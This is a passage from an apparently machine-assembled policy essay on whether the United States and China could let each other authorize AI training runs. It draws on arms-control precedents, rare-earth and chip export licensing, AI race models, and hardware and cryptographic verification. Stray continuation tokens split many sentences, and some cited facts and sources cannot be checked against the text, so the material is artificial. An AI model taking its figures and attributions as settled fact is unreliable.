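Closer monitoring also gives the monitor more information it could use in a war or an arms race. At some point the monitor would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping to the deal, and the monitored state won't agree to be that open. Suppose that point comes when the chance of detection reaches 60 percent. In the first example, the two states could settle on any level between 33 and 60 percent. In the second, no level of monitoring satisfies both. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, the states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

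They expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity is quick, easy to hide or similar to civilian work, and when the state keeps other secrets in the same place. AI training looks much like other commercial computing, and the data centers used for it also hold model weights and customers' data. If developers can reach the frontier with fairly small runs, as Kaplan expects, a hidden run is harder to detect and more worthwhile for the state hiding it. Unlike the monitor in the model, an authorizer could also exploit what it learned by delaying the run that worried it most, without starting a war or building anything itself.

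### Deals that worked and deals that failed

Between the two world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check whether countries kept to the limits, and no country had to admit inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told airliners from bombers, as they had in Germany after the First World War.

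Britain refused to accept such inspections on its own territory. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty considered this tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. If inspections exposed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might also stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

A rival can watch the construction of a large data center from above, as it could a battleship's. It can't tell from outside whether the work inside is permitted, which makes that work more like an aircraft factory's. On Coe and Vaynman's theory, the United States and China should therefore find it easier to limit the number of large data centers than to restrict what developers train in them. The British case also suggests that a host state might have weaknesses to hide. If its training runs kept failing, the rival would see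 this in the usage records, and allies who relied on the host state's technology might eventually find out too.

During the Cold War, better spying made some agreements possible. Talks in 1964 on freezing the number of nuclear weapons failed, but similar talks a few years later led to the SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missiles without visiting the sites.

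Satellites couldn't track intermediate-range missiles, which were smaller and moved on trucks. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned these missiles, succeeded with a narrower plan. The United States proposed inspecting only one missile factory on each side. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments knew that this would miss some violations. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military secrets.

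This precedent is encouraging for AI because two hostile states agreed to check one fact and leave the rest hidden. But a sensor at the factory gate can check a missile's size and shape, whereas a forbidden training run may use the same chips, building and software as a permitted one. The states would therefore need a different way to reveal a single fact about a training run.

The START treaty of 1991 required the two countries to share data that resembles a metering record. During test flights, missiles transmit measurements called telemetry, such as their acceleration. The treaty required each side to broadcast these measurements, mostly without encryption, and to give the other side recordings. Each side could use the recordings to check how much weight the other's missiles could carry and how many warheads they might release. The New START treaty of 2010 reduced the exchange to at most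 five launches a year.

The telemetry exchanges show that rivals can share technical data routinely for years. But each side had long tried to intercept the other's broadcasts, so the exchanges added less exposure than they might seem to have. Detailed readings from AI chips, by contrast, would give a rival data that it mostly can't collect from a distance. The limit of five launches would also be hard to copy, because an authorizer that saw records from only a few training runs could not rule out violations in the others.

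Iraq tried to protect itself by restricting where inspectors could go. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM had to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also organized his personal protection. Anyone who inspected them thoroughly would have learned how to overthrow him, and the United States was trying to remove him from power.

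An international inspectorate could in principle protect a state's secrets by examining everything and reporting only whether the state has complied. In Iraq, however, the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, according to Coe and Vaynman, who cite research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed visits mostly at sites connected to Saddam's security.

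American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States and Iraq would have avoided war if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. That is hard to know, because American officials also wanted him gone for other reasons.

The same misunderstanding could easily arise over AI. A host state that refused to describe a military cluster would look just like one hiding a forbidden training run there. If the authorizer's spies joined an international inspection team, the host state would have good reason to keep the whole team out. But the United States and China are much better able than Iraq was to refuse a demand or retaliate for a breach. Neither government's survival depends on keeping visitors out of a data center, so the trade-off should be less severe for them.

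Concern about exposing private companies' secrets can also prevent an agreement. In July 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty banning biological weapons. The draft allowed a visited country to restrict access to sensitive areas, but American negotiators argued that it would still put national security and companies' confidential information at risk, while doing little to catch cheats.

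This case resembles AI more than the missile treaties do, because private firms own most of the relevant laboratories and do mostly legitimate work in them. Drug companies worried about losing secrets to competitors, as AI developers would. But visits to a drug company would have been occasional, whereas an AI developer might have to describe its plans before every large training run.

The three settings Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off mattered in some very costly arms races, but not how often it is the decisive obstacle, because they chose the cases for variety rather than at random. The best evidence is that negotiators described the problem themselves. In a 1951 report, for instance, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union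 to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

### What China asks before it exports rare earths

A government that disliked the terms of these negotiations could walk away, but companies that need a rival's goods often can't. In April 2025, China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and fighter jets. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Zhou (2026), who advises European companies on the rules. The Chinese supplier submits the license application, but the foreign customer has to provide much of the information in it.

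The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) requires license applicants to submit contracts, a technical description of the goods, and documents that identify the end user and the end use. It also lets the commerce ministry ask for unspecified "other materials". The ministry has 45 working days to decide, but it can pause that period while it consults experts or visits the end user. After the export, the supplier has to report when the goods arrived, where they were installed and how they are being used.

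In practice, the ministry asked for much more than the basic list. On some forms, it requested manufacturing diagrams, customer details, three years of production figures, forecasts for the next three, and photographs showing where a product contained the minerals, according to ThePrint's *For rare earth trade, German firms are handing over secrets*. The supply-chain consultant Cameron Johnson reports in Johnson and Triolo's *Navigating China's Rare Earth Export Controls* that officials also asked some companies for chemical compositions and processing methods. He fears that a competitor could use these to copy a product that took years to develop. Many of the companies had signed contracts that forbade them to reveal their customers or technical details, even to governments.

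Companies complained about China's demands for business data but often complied. According to The Tribune's *China demands sensitive business data for rare earth exports, raising global concern*, Andrea Pratesi said his company had sent pictures and a video of its production line, the names of its customers, and some orders with the names blurred out. Frank Eckard, who runs the German magnet maker Magnosphere, said China was getting information officially instead of trying to steal it.

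China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2025), defended the controls in October 2025 by citing the metals' military uses and China's duty to prevent the spread of weapons. It promised to approve every compliant application for civilian use. It also accused the United States of a double standard, since the American control list covers over 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900. The military concern is reasonable, because the metals do go into weapons, and it explains why officials want to know the end user. Their need for a diagram of the production line is harder to explain on those grounds.

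Approvals were slow. ThePrint reports that 22 companies surveyed by the European Chamber of Commerce in China that September had filed 141 applications, of which only 19 had succeeded. To get faster approvals, the German embassy in Beijing gave China a list of priority cases. This helped larger companies, but it also showed China which supplies mattered most to Germany. A host state that asked its rival to authorize one training run faster would also reveal its priorities.

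The German government knew less about its own companies' supply chains than China did. Its economy ministry sent companies questionnaires to find out what China was collecting, but the companies didn't answer. They had less reason to fear the ministry than to fear losing their supplies. Governments could face the same problem with AI if developers needed a rival state's approval for training runs more urgently than their own government's goodwill.

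Detailed information also helps China keep its customers dependent. Chinese officials signaled that if a company ordered more than it needed, they would suspect it of diverting the metals to military uses or to the United States, and large German manufacturers have almost given up on emergency stockpiles. Production forecasts let officials check orders against needs. This check is a sensible way to catch smugglers, but it also prevents honest companies from preparing for a cutoff. An authorizer that knew exactly how much compute each AI project required could likewise approve only enough to finish it.

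Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, told Bloomberg that this information could help Chinese companies dominate their markets and show Beijing how NATO countries' defense industries fit together. So far, nobody appears to have documented a case in which officials passed an applicant's secrets to a Chinese competitor. This is only mildly reassuring, since such leaks are hard to prove and competitors need time to turn a stolen process into a product.

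China later eased licensing for some exporters. An ordinary license covers one export to one customer, while a general license covers repeated exports to one or more customers for up to three years. To qualify for a general license, an exporter needs a system for checking its own compliance, a record of past exports and fairly stable customers. In December 2025, MOFCOM (2025) announced that it had approved some applications.

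A general license could cover routine training runs by developers with a good record. The rival would receive one description of a developer's program instead of a dated request for every run. But Chinese exporters with general licenses have to describe their sales channels and customers in advance and report how the goods are used, so the ministry still gets much of the sensitive information. A general license for AI training would hide the timing of runs only if the host state could delay its usage reports or summarize them.

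### What Washington asks before it exports chips

American export licenses for AI chips involve the same two rivals and much of the same information as permission for training runs would. The United States refused nearly all exports of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China until January 2026, when it began to consider applications case by case. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what an exporter such as Nvidia has to provide.

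| What the exporter provides | What Washington can learn |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the chips' total computing power in China stays below half of what American customers have received | How much capacity these chips add in China |
| A list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or from companies based there | Which developers rent the chips instead of owning them |
| The buyer's procedures for checking its customers | How easily a military user could get access under another name |
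| A description of physical security | How the buyer protects the site |
| Confirmation that the chips are not for military use | A statement to compare with intelligence |
| For cloud providers, a promise not to give models' weights to undisclosed users without permission | Who is likely to receive models trained on the chips |

An American laboratory also has to test samples of the chips before they leave the United States. The bureau plans to check the exporter's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate", which could include the work of intelligence agencies.

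The rules don't require a Chinese developer to seek approval for each training run or to report its size and dates. But they do bar military users and limit who can receive the weights after the sale. An American analyst could combine the list of remote users with the number of chips to estimate which Chinese developers could train large models, which is hard to learn from satellite images.

For example, the United States allowed each of the first buyers up to about 100,000 H200s (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That many chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, but the license doesn't show whether such a run takes place. Most of the chips also had to stay outside mainland China, so a buyer might never be able to use them all together.

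Nvidia has to collect much of this information from its Chinese customers, and it was reluctant to accept the terms. *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that in early February the United States was willing to let ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, buy H200 chips, but Nvidia had not agreed to the requirement to check users' identities as drafted. Nvidia said that the identity checks were not the problem and that the conditions as a whole had to be commercially practical. Chinese customers held back their orders until they knew the conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* (2026).

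The Chinese government responded with its own permission system. In July it told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A Chinese developer therefore has to justify its purchase to Beijing, and Nvidia also describes that developer to Washington.

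Beijing said it was concerned that American chips might hold back China's own chip industry and create a cybersecurity risk. China's embassy in Washington said it opposed the politicization and "weaponisation" of technological issues in general, without singling out the demand for data. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that an American official told Congress on July 14 that exports so far had been minimal. James described the first approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Because there were so many other reasons for the delay, it's impossible to tell how much the disclosure rules contributed.

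The forms may also be less informative than they look. New York Times reporters visited the addresses of two Chinese companies that had permission to buy H200s and found empty offices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Some of the companies' executives had links to firms that the United States had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head had pressed staff to approve sales faster. A rival learns little from a detailed form if nobody checks the answers, and if it discovered false answers on one form, it would probably demand more evidence on the next.

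German manufacturers and Chinese AI developers were in different bargaining positions. Germany gets 95 percent of its rare earths from China, so its companies handed over secrets to keep their factories running. Chinese developers could wait for better terms because they could buy Chinese chips or rent computing power abroad. A digital license built into every AI chip would take away that choice. A developer that refused to answer the authorizer's questions couldn't switch to another supplier unless its own country made chips that worked without the rival's signature.

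## Would a better-informed rival make the competition safer or more dangerous?

Hiding its training runs protects a state's secrets but may also frighten its rival into taking risks to keep up, so some disclosure could make the host state safer. Researchers have built formal models of this problem since 2013. In several of them, information calms rivals when one is far ahead and alarms them when they are close. But these models leave out an authorizer's power to refuse a run, which changes the results considerably.

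### The case for letting a rival see

Ignorance of a rival's progress has made past races worse. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to study atomic bombs, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote him and describe a similar mistake in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40.

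Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup. But by 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000 missiles, so learning the truth didn't stop a race already under way.

Fear of falling behind could also make officials reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival. It also predicts that racing would encourage secrecy, which would make each side's fears harder to correct.

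Some AI developers say they would slow down if they could be sure that others would too. When Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, he replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. An authorizer would have some evidence of whether its rival was slowing down, because it would see whether the rival kept requesting new runs.

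Treasury Secretary Bessent made the general argument for openness when he proposed the incident alert system, saying that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a similar view from Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who said that designated contacts and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, especially where the danger is miscalculation. The article also quotes Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who doubted that the system would do much to reduce competition.

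The argument also applies to permission for training runs, though neither Bessent nor Sun was talking about that. If satellites showed a large new data center starting up in Inner Mongolia or Texas, the other side's analysts could check it against the requests they had received instead of guessing. The check would prevent a false alarm only if they believed the requests were complete, and it would confirm their fears if the host state really was about to take the lead.

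### A model in which information raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

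A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its enmity toward its rivals. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The last two columns give the risk when team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B is either close or far behind.

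| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster | A = 1.5, B = 1.4 | A = 1.5, B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 90% | 0% |

A team that knows nothing has little reason to cut safety. Cutting it from 1 to 0.9 would raise the team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but also add a 10 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so both teams take full precautions.

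Once each team knows its own capability, weak teams take big risks and strong teams are more careful. With these numbers, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. Team A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public and the teams are close, team B can see that it would win by cutting its precautions a little. Team A would respond by cutting its own, and so on. Since team B gets nothing if it loses, it eventually abandons all precautions and reaches a score of 1.4. Team A then has to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, which raises the risk of disaster to 90 percent. But if team B has a capability of only 0.5, it can't catch up whatever it does, so team A can take full precautions.

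States already know something about their own capability, so authorization would move them roughly from the second row of the table to the third. This raises the average risk in the example but can lower it in other cases. If the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk falls from 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 percent when both capabilities are public. Disclosure might therefore benefit two governments that could tolerate each other's success, even though it would endanger bitter enemies.

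### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. They give each of two states this chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and more than 99 percent if m is 50.

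When a small lead hardly affects the outcome, cutting safety to gain one makes little sense, even for rivals who know they are closely matched. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, making capabilities public lowers the risk if m is below about 6 and raises it if m is higher. That example assumes an enmity of 0.9, so public information can reduce the danger even between states that strongly dislike each other.

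Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and more decisive when a technology builds on an existing one or is nearly finished. They illustrate the danger of close races with Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower began treating the American satellite program as urgent only after the launch, and the United States orbited its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built several nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to build their own.

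These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The United States believed it was far behind in missiles when it was ahead, and a rushed satellite could not have caused a global disaster. It is also hard to estimate m, or how decisive the AI race is. It may be high because new AI models build on earlier ones, or low because the size of a training run is a poor guide to how good the model will be and a lead of a few months may not give a state lasting power. Officials will act on what they believe about m, so a government convinced that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the world is most likely to react badly to news of a close race.

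### Seeing a rival in time to respond

Armstrong and Emery-Xu model a single choice, so the rivals can't make an agreement and punish whoever breaks it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race that continues over time. Two developers can each advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances more slowly than that maximum. As long as neither gets ahead of safety research, there is no risk of disaster. Each has an incentive to race ahead for profit, but if the other finds out, it will race too.

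The agreement therefore depends on how long a developer can hide its progress, since it builds up a lead before its rival can respond. Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a developer's profits by 82 percent and cuts its rival's by a third. Safety research moves at half that speed, and both developers discount future profits at 30 percent a year. The longest delay that still lets them keep to a safe pace depends on the rate of disaster once someone gets ahead of safety research:

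| Rate of disaster per year | Longest delay before progress becomes visible |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | No delay is short enough |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 20% | 2.9 years |
| 30% or more | Any delay |

The calculation uses invented inputs, but it shows that openness matters most when the danger is moderate. If disaster is very unlikely, the developers race even if they see everything, and if it is very likely, they hold back out of fear even without disclosure. Some developers have kept finished models private for about six months, whereas a request for permission would reveal a run before it began.

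Fudenberg and Koh's model is about companies, though they think its results might also apply to the United States and China. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, could reveal a developer's internal progress. Between states, such an evaluator could provide much of the reassurance that authorization would, without giving the rival a veto.

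Faster disclosure can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider developers who can stop permanently but don't fully trust each other to be rational. With moderate trust, quicker detection means each developer loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Both may then keep going, although fast enough detection restores the agreement to stop. An authorizer that received monthly summaries might therefore do worse than one that received weekly reports or none.

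### What changes when the rival can refuse

In these models, a competitor that learns it is behind can speed up, take more risks or give up. A rival that authorizes the leader's training runs can also refuse them, so it doesn't need to abandon its own precautions to avoid losing.

Suppose that the two teams in the close race are states with an enmity of 0.5. Without vetoes, the leader would set its safety at 0.2. Now give each state a veto, and assume that if one refuses, the other refuses in return and nobody builds the technology. The models assign no value to that outcome, so let it be 0.4 for both states. The leader's success is worth 0.5 to the laggard, which therefore approves the run only if:

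0.5 × safety ≥ 0.4

The leader has to raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.8 to get permission, and it still prefers this to a ban, so disclosure combined with a veto makes the race much safer here. But if enmity is 0.7, even a perfectly safe run by the leader is worth only 0.3 to the laggard, so the laggard will refuse every request.

A one-sided veto works worse than a mutual one. If only the laggard could refuse, it would block the leader and then build the technology itself, taking as many precautions as it liked. The leader would have no reason to accept this arrangement and a strong incentive to train in secret. On this reasoning, two states that each need the other's permission are more likely to approve runs than a state with sole control over its rival. Real states would also make many requests over several years, so if one refused unreasonably in March, the other could refuse its request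 in June.

The laggard in this example can see how safe the leader's run is. By contrast, a request that gives only the run's size and dates would indicate how powerful the model might become, but not what precautions the developer was taking. An authorizer that didn't know about those precautions might refuse a run it would otherwise have approved. So the host state may sometimes want to disclose more than the rules require, at least about safety.

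The models also treat each side's capability as fixed and all information as true, which are doubtful assumptions for AI. A host state could exaggerate its plans, and its rival could learn from an honest request how to improve its own AI systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. If requests helped a lagging state in the same way, they could turn a wide capability gap, which is generally safe in the models, into a narrow one.

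### What a leader and a laggard each gain

Suppose the United States and China request training runs that will end on the same day. Their methods are equally good, but one run is four times as large as the other. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the larger run's model will be about five months ahead.

The leader learns from the laggard's request that it could spend three months on safety testing and still release its model first. The laggard learns that to catch up it needs either four times as much compute or methods about nine months more advanced. It might decide that catching up is hopeless, or use these figures to persuade its government to pay for more chips.

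How a laggard reacts depends partly on how hostile it is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. In that case, learning that it was far behind could make a laggard more reckless, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues found.

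A state that is losing the race might also attack out of desperation. In a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, a state's estimate of how soon its rival will finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the weapons program does. Permission requests would make that estimate much more precise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games about an AI race. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI, and deception was common even after players agreed to slow down. These findings are weak evidence of what governments would do, because they come from the recollections of three people who ran the games and because players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war.

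With a veto, either side could delay the other. The laggard could erase the leader's advantage by holding up the larger run for five months, while the leader could preserve it by refusing the smaller run. Each government has already raised the objection that suits its position. Sedensky notes that Trump has said slowing AI development would help China catch up, and Lim and Kok write that Beijing has objected to measures that could limit its ability to do so.

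*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. When the rewards of leading are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is of certain sizes, so both sides would need to know fairly accurately who was ahead and by how much.

The leader could also promise to share the profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues and find that companies rarely want to withdraw from it after learning each other's capabilities. But in the table's close race, giving away half the winner's gains to causes that both sides valued fully would raise the winner's safety only from 0.1 to 0.2. States would probably need to combine profit-sharing with direct limits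 on risky runs.

### The risks of building verification together

The two states would have to design much of this arrangement together, which carries risks even before anyone files a request. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four such risks. The table's middle column summarizes how the paper applies them to joint research on verification, and the right-hand column extends that analysis to a rival that authorizes runs.

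| Risk | Joint research on verification | Authorization of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable worldwide | Mostly low, because checking a known fact rarely improves a model | Also low |
| Helping the rival more than oneself | Avoidable if the methods check only facts that both sides already know | Higher, because requests contain plans that the rival doesn't know |
| Exposing other secrets | Researchers may have to discuss sensitive hardware, and inspectors may notice security systems | Similar, but repeated with each inspection |
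| Giving the rival a chance to do harm | A rival could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance | A rival could also hide a way to shut down chips |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that states can cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared safety protocols than on shared infrastructure or model testing. Joint testing, for example, could teach a rival how to get better performance from its own models. They don't advise states to avoid infrastructure and testing altogether. But their favorable view of verification applies to developing the methods, and a state could reasonably agree to help develop them while refusing to let a rival authorize its runs.

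They suggest making hidden flaws easier to find by developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders who discover problems. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory to observe military activity. The planes could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect them before takeoff. Two states could take the same approach to AI by agreeing on exactly what a measuring device records and letting both sides' engineers take it apart before anyone installs it in a data center.

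## How could a state prove that a run is permitted without describing it?

Two states that agree on exactly what a measuring device records could also agree that it reports only whether a run is permitted. The authorizer would receive a yes or a no without seeing the run's size, its dates or what the chips were computing. Nobody can do this yet for a large training run, but researchers have designed several methods and begun testing parts of them.

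Nuclear weapons inspectors have a similar problem. They can check whether an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements also reveal secrets about its design. Engineers therefore put a device called an information barrier between the sensor and the inspector. It analyzes the measurements and shows only whether the object passed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives two examples. CIVET runs software that both sides developed, on hardware simple enough for both to inspect. TRIS uses custom electronics built only to analyze a compressed radiation spectrum.

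Both sides depend on the same device. The host worries that it secretly transmits the measurements, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to approve a fake. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Nvidia's H100, with 80 billion transistors, is far more complex.

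*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic. It reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement would pose no harder problems than nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes developing a secure and affordable way to check AI hardware without exposing secrets.

### What a state can prove before, during and after a run

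A run that will use 100,000 chips for 90 days will reach about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the host state has to prove that this run will stay under 10^27 FLOP. A good method would convince the authorizer of this without revealing that the run will use less than a third of the permitted amount. What the host state can prove depends on the timing of the proof.

| When | What the host state can prove | What remains uncertain |
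|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The plan needs fewer than 10^27 operations, or the chips will stop at that limit | Whether the developer will follow the plan, if nothing enforces the limit |
| During the run | The total so far is under the limit, and randomly chosen steps match the plan | Whether the developer will stop in time, if nothing enforces the limit |
| After the run | The whole run stayed under the limit | Whether other chips trained the same model further |

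The host state could prove that the planned numbers of parameters and training tokens imply fewer than 10^27 operations, while keeping both numbers secret. But the developer could then train a different, larger model, so the methods below mostly aim to show that the chips follow the plan.

The claim also has to cover any earlier training behind the model. The host state could attach to each saved model a certified total of the training done so far, and the next run would start counting from that total. The authorizer would know that the limit covered all the training, but not which earlier model the developer had used.

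Electricity meters alone can't prove that a run is permitted, because they can't confirm that the declared work took place. In their study of power readings, Kimpson and colleagues had to assume that it did. They leave confirming it to other methods, including recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs.

### A signed statement from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps data secret from outsiders and can provide evidence of which program it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a black box that hides everything by default and reveals only selected results.

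To use one for the example claim, the two states would first agree on a small counting program and publish it. The host state would load this program into the protected part of every chip, along with its secret training code. Each chip would then calculate a hash of the counting program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and sign the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The authorizer could check the signature and the hash before the run to confirm that the agreed program would do the counting.

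During the run, the counting programs would add up the operations on all the chips and stop the run if the total reached 10^27. Afterwards, they would release one signed statement that the run had stayed under the limit. The authorizer would see this statement and the fingerprint of a program it already knew. It might also see how many chips took part, because it would have to check that the host state hadn't left any out of the count.

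Both states would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone with access to the manufacturer's keys could sign a false statement, and a hidden flaw in the protected part of the chip could leak the training code. If American developers trained on Nvidia chips, China would have to accept an American company's word about American runs. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese runs on Huawei chips. Cankaya doubts that rivals would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own.

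The extra computing cost is fairly low. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe this approach as fast compared with cryptographic proofs. The software has also become easier to use. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written programs, but newer ones can protect an entire virtual computer, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit, and also published Cankaya's paper.)

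The main technical obstacle is the number of chips, which is 100,000 for the run in the example. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that, as of April 2025, the protection available on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several of them. They also reported that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support this, and that Amazon was developing network cards to encrypt all traffic between servers. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described attestation as suitable for tasks on a single chip rather than for a full frontier training run.

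According to Lawfare, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, have demonstrated a mutually private evaluation, in which the tester doesn't see the model and the developer doesn't see the test. Rival states could use the same approach for a rule that requires a safety test, revealing only whether the model passed. But testing a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so the demonstration is little evidence of whether a state could verify the size of a large training run this way.

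### A proof that doesn't depend on the chip's maker

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one, the developer first publishes commitments, which are fingerprints of its secret plan, data and weights. Nobody can work out the contents from the fingerprints, but if the developer later changes the contents, the fingerprints will no longer match.

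Next, the developer turns the calculation it wants to prove into a huge set of equations. It then has to answer random challenges about them, which it would almost certainly fail if its claim were false. The authorizer can check the finished proof within milliseconds or seconds, no matter who made the chips.

Producing the proof takes much longer. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass of text through a 13-billion-parameter model takes nearly 15 minutes. In their own measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one step of fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training) took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving every step of a frontier run would require thousands of times as much computing as the run.

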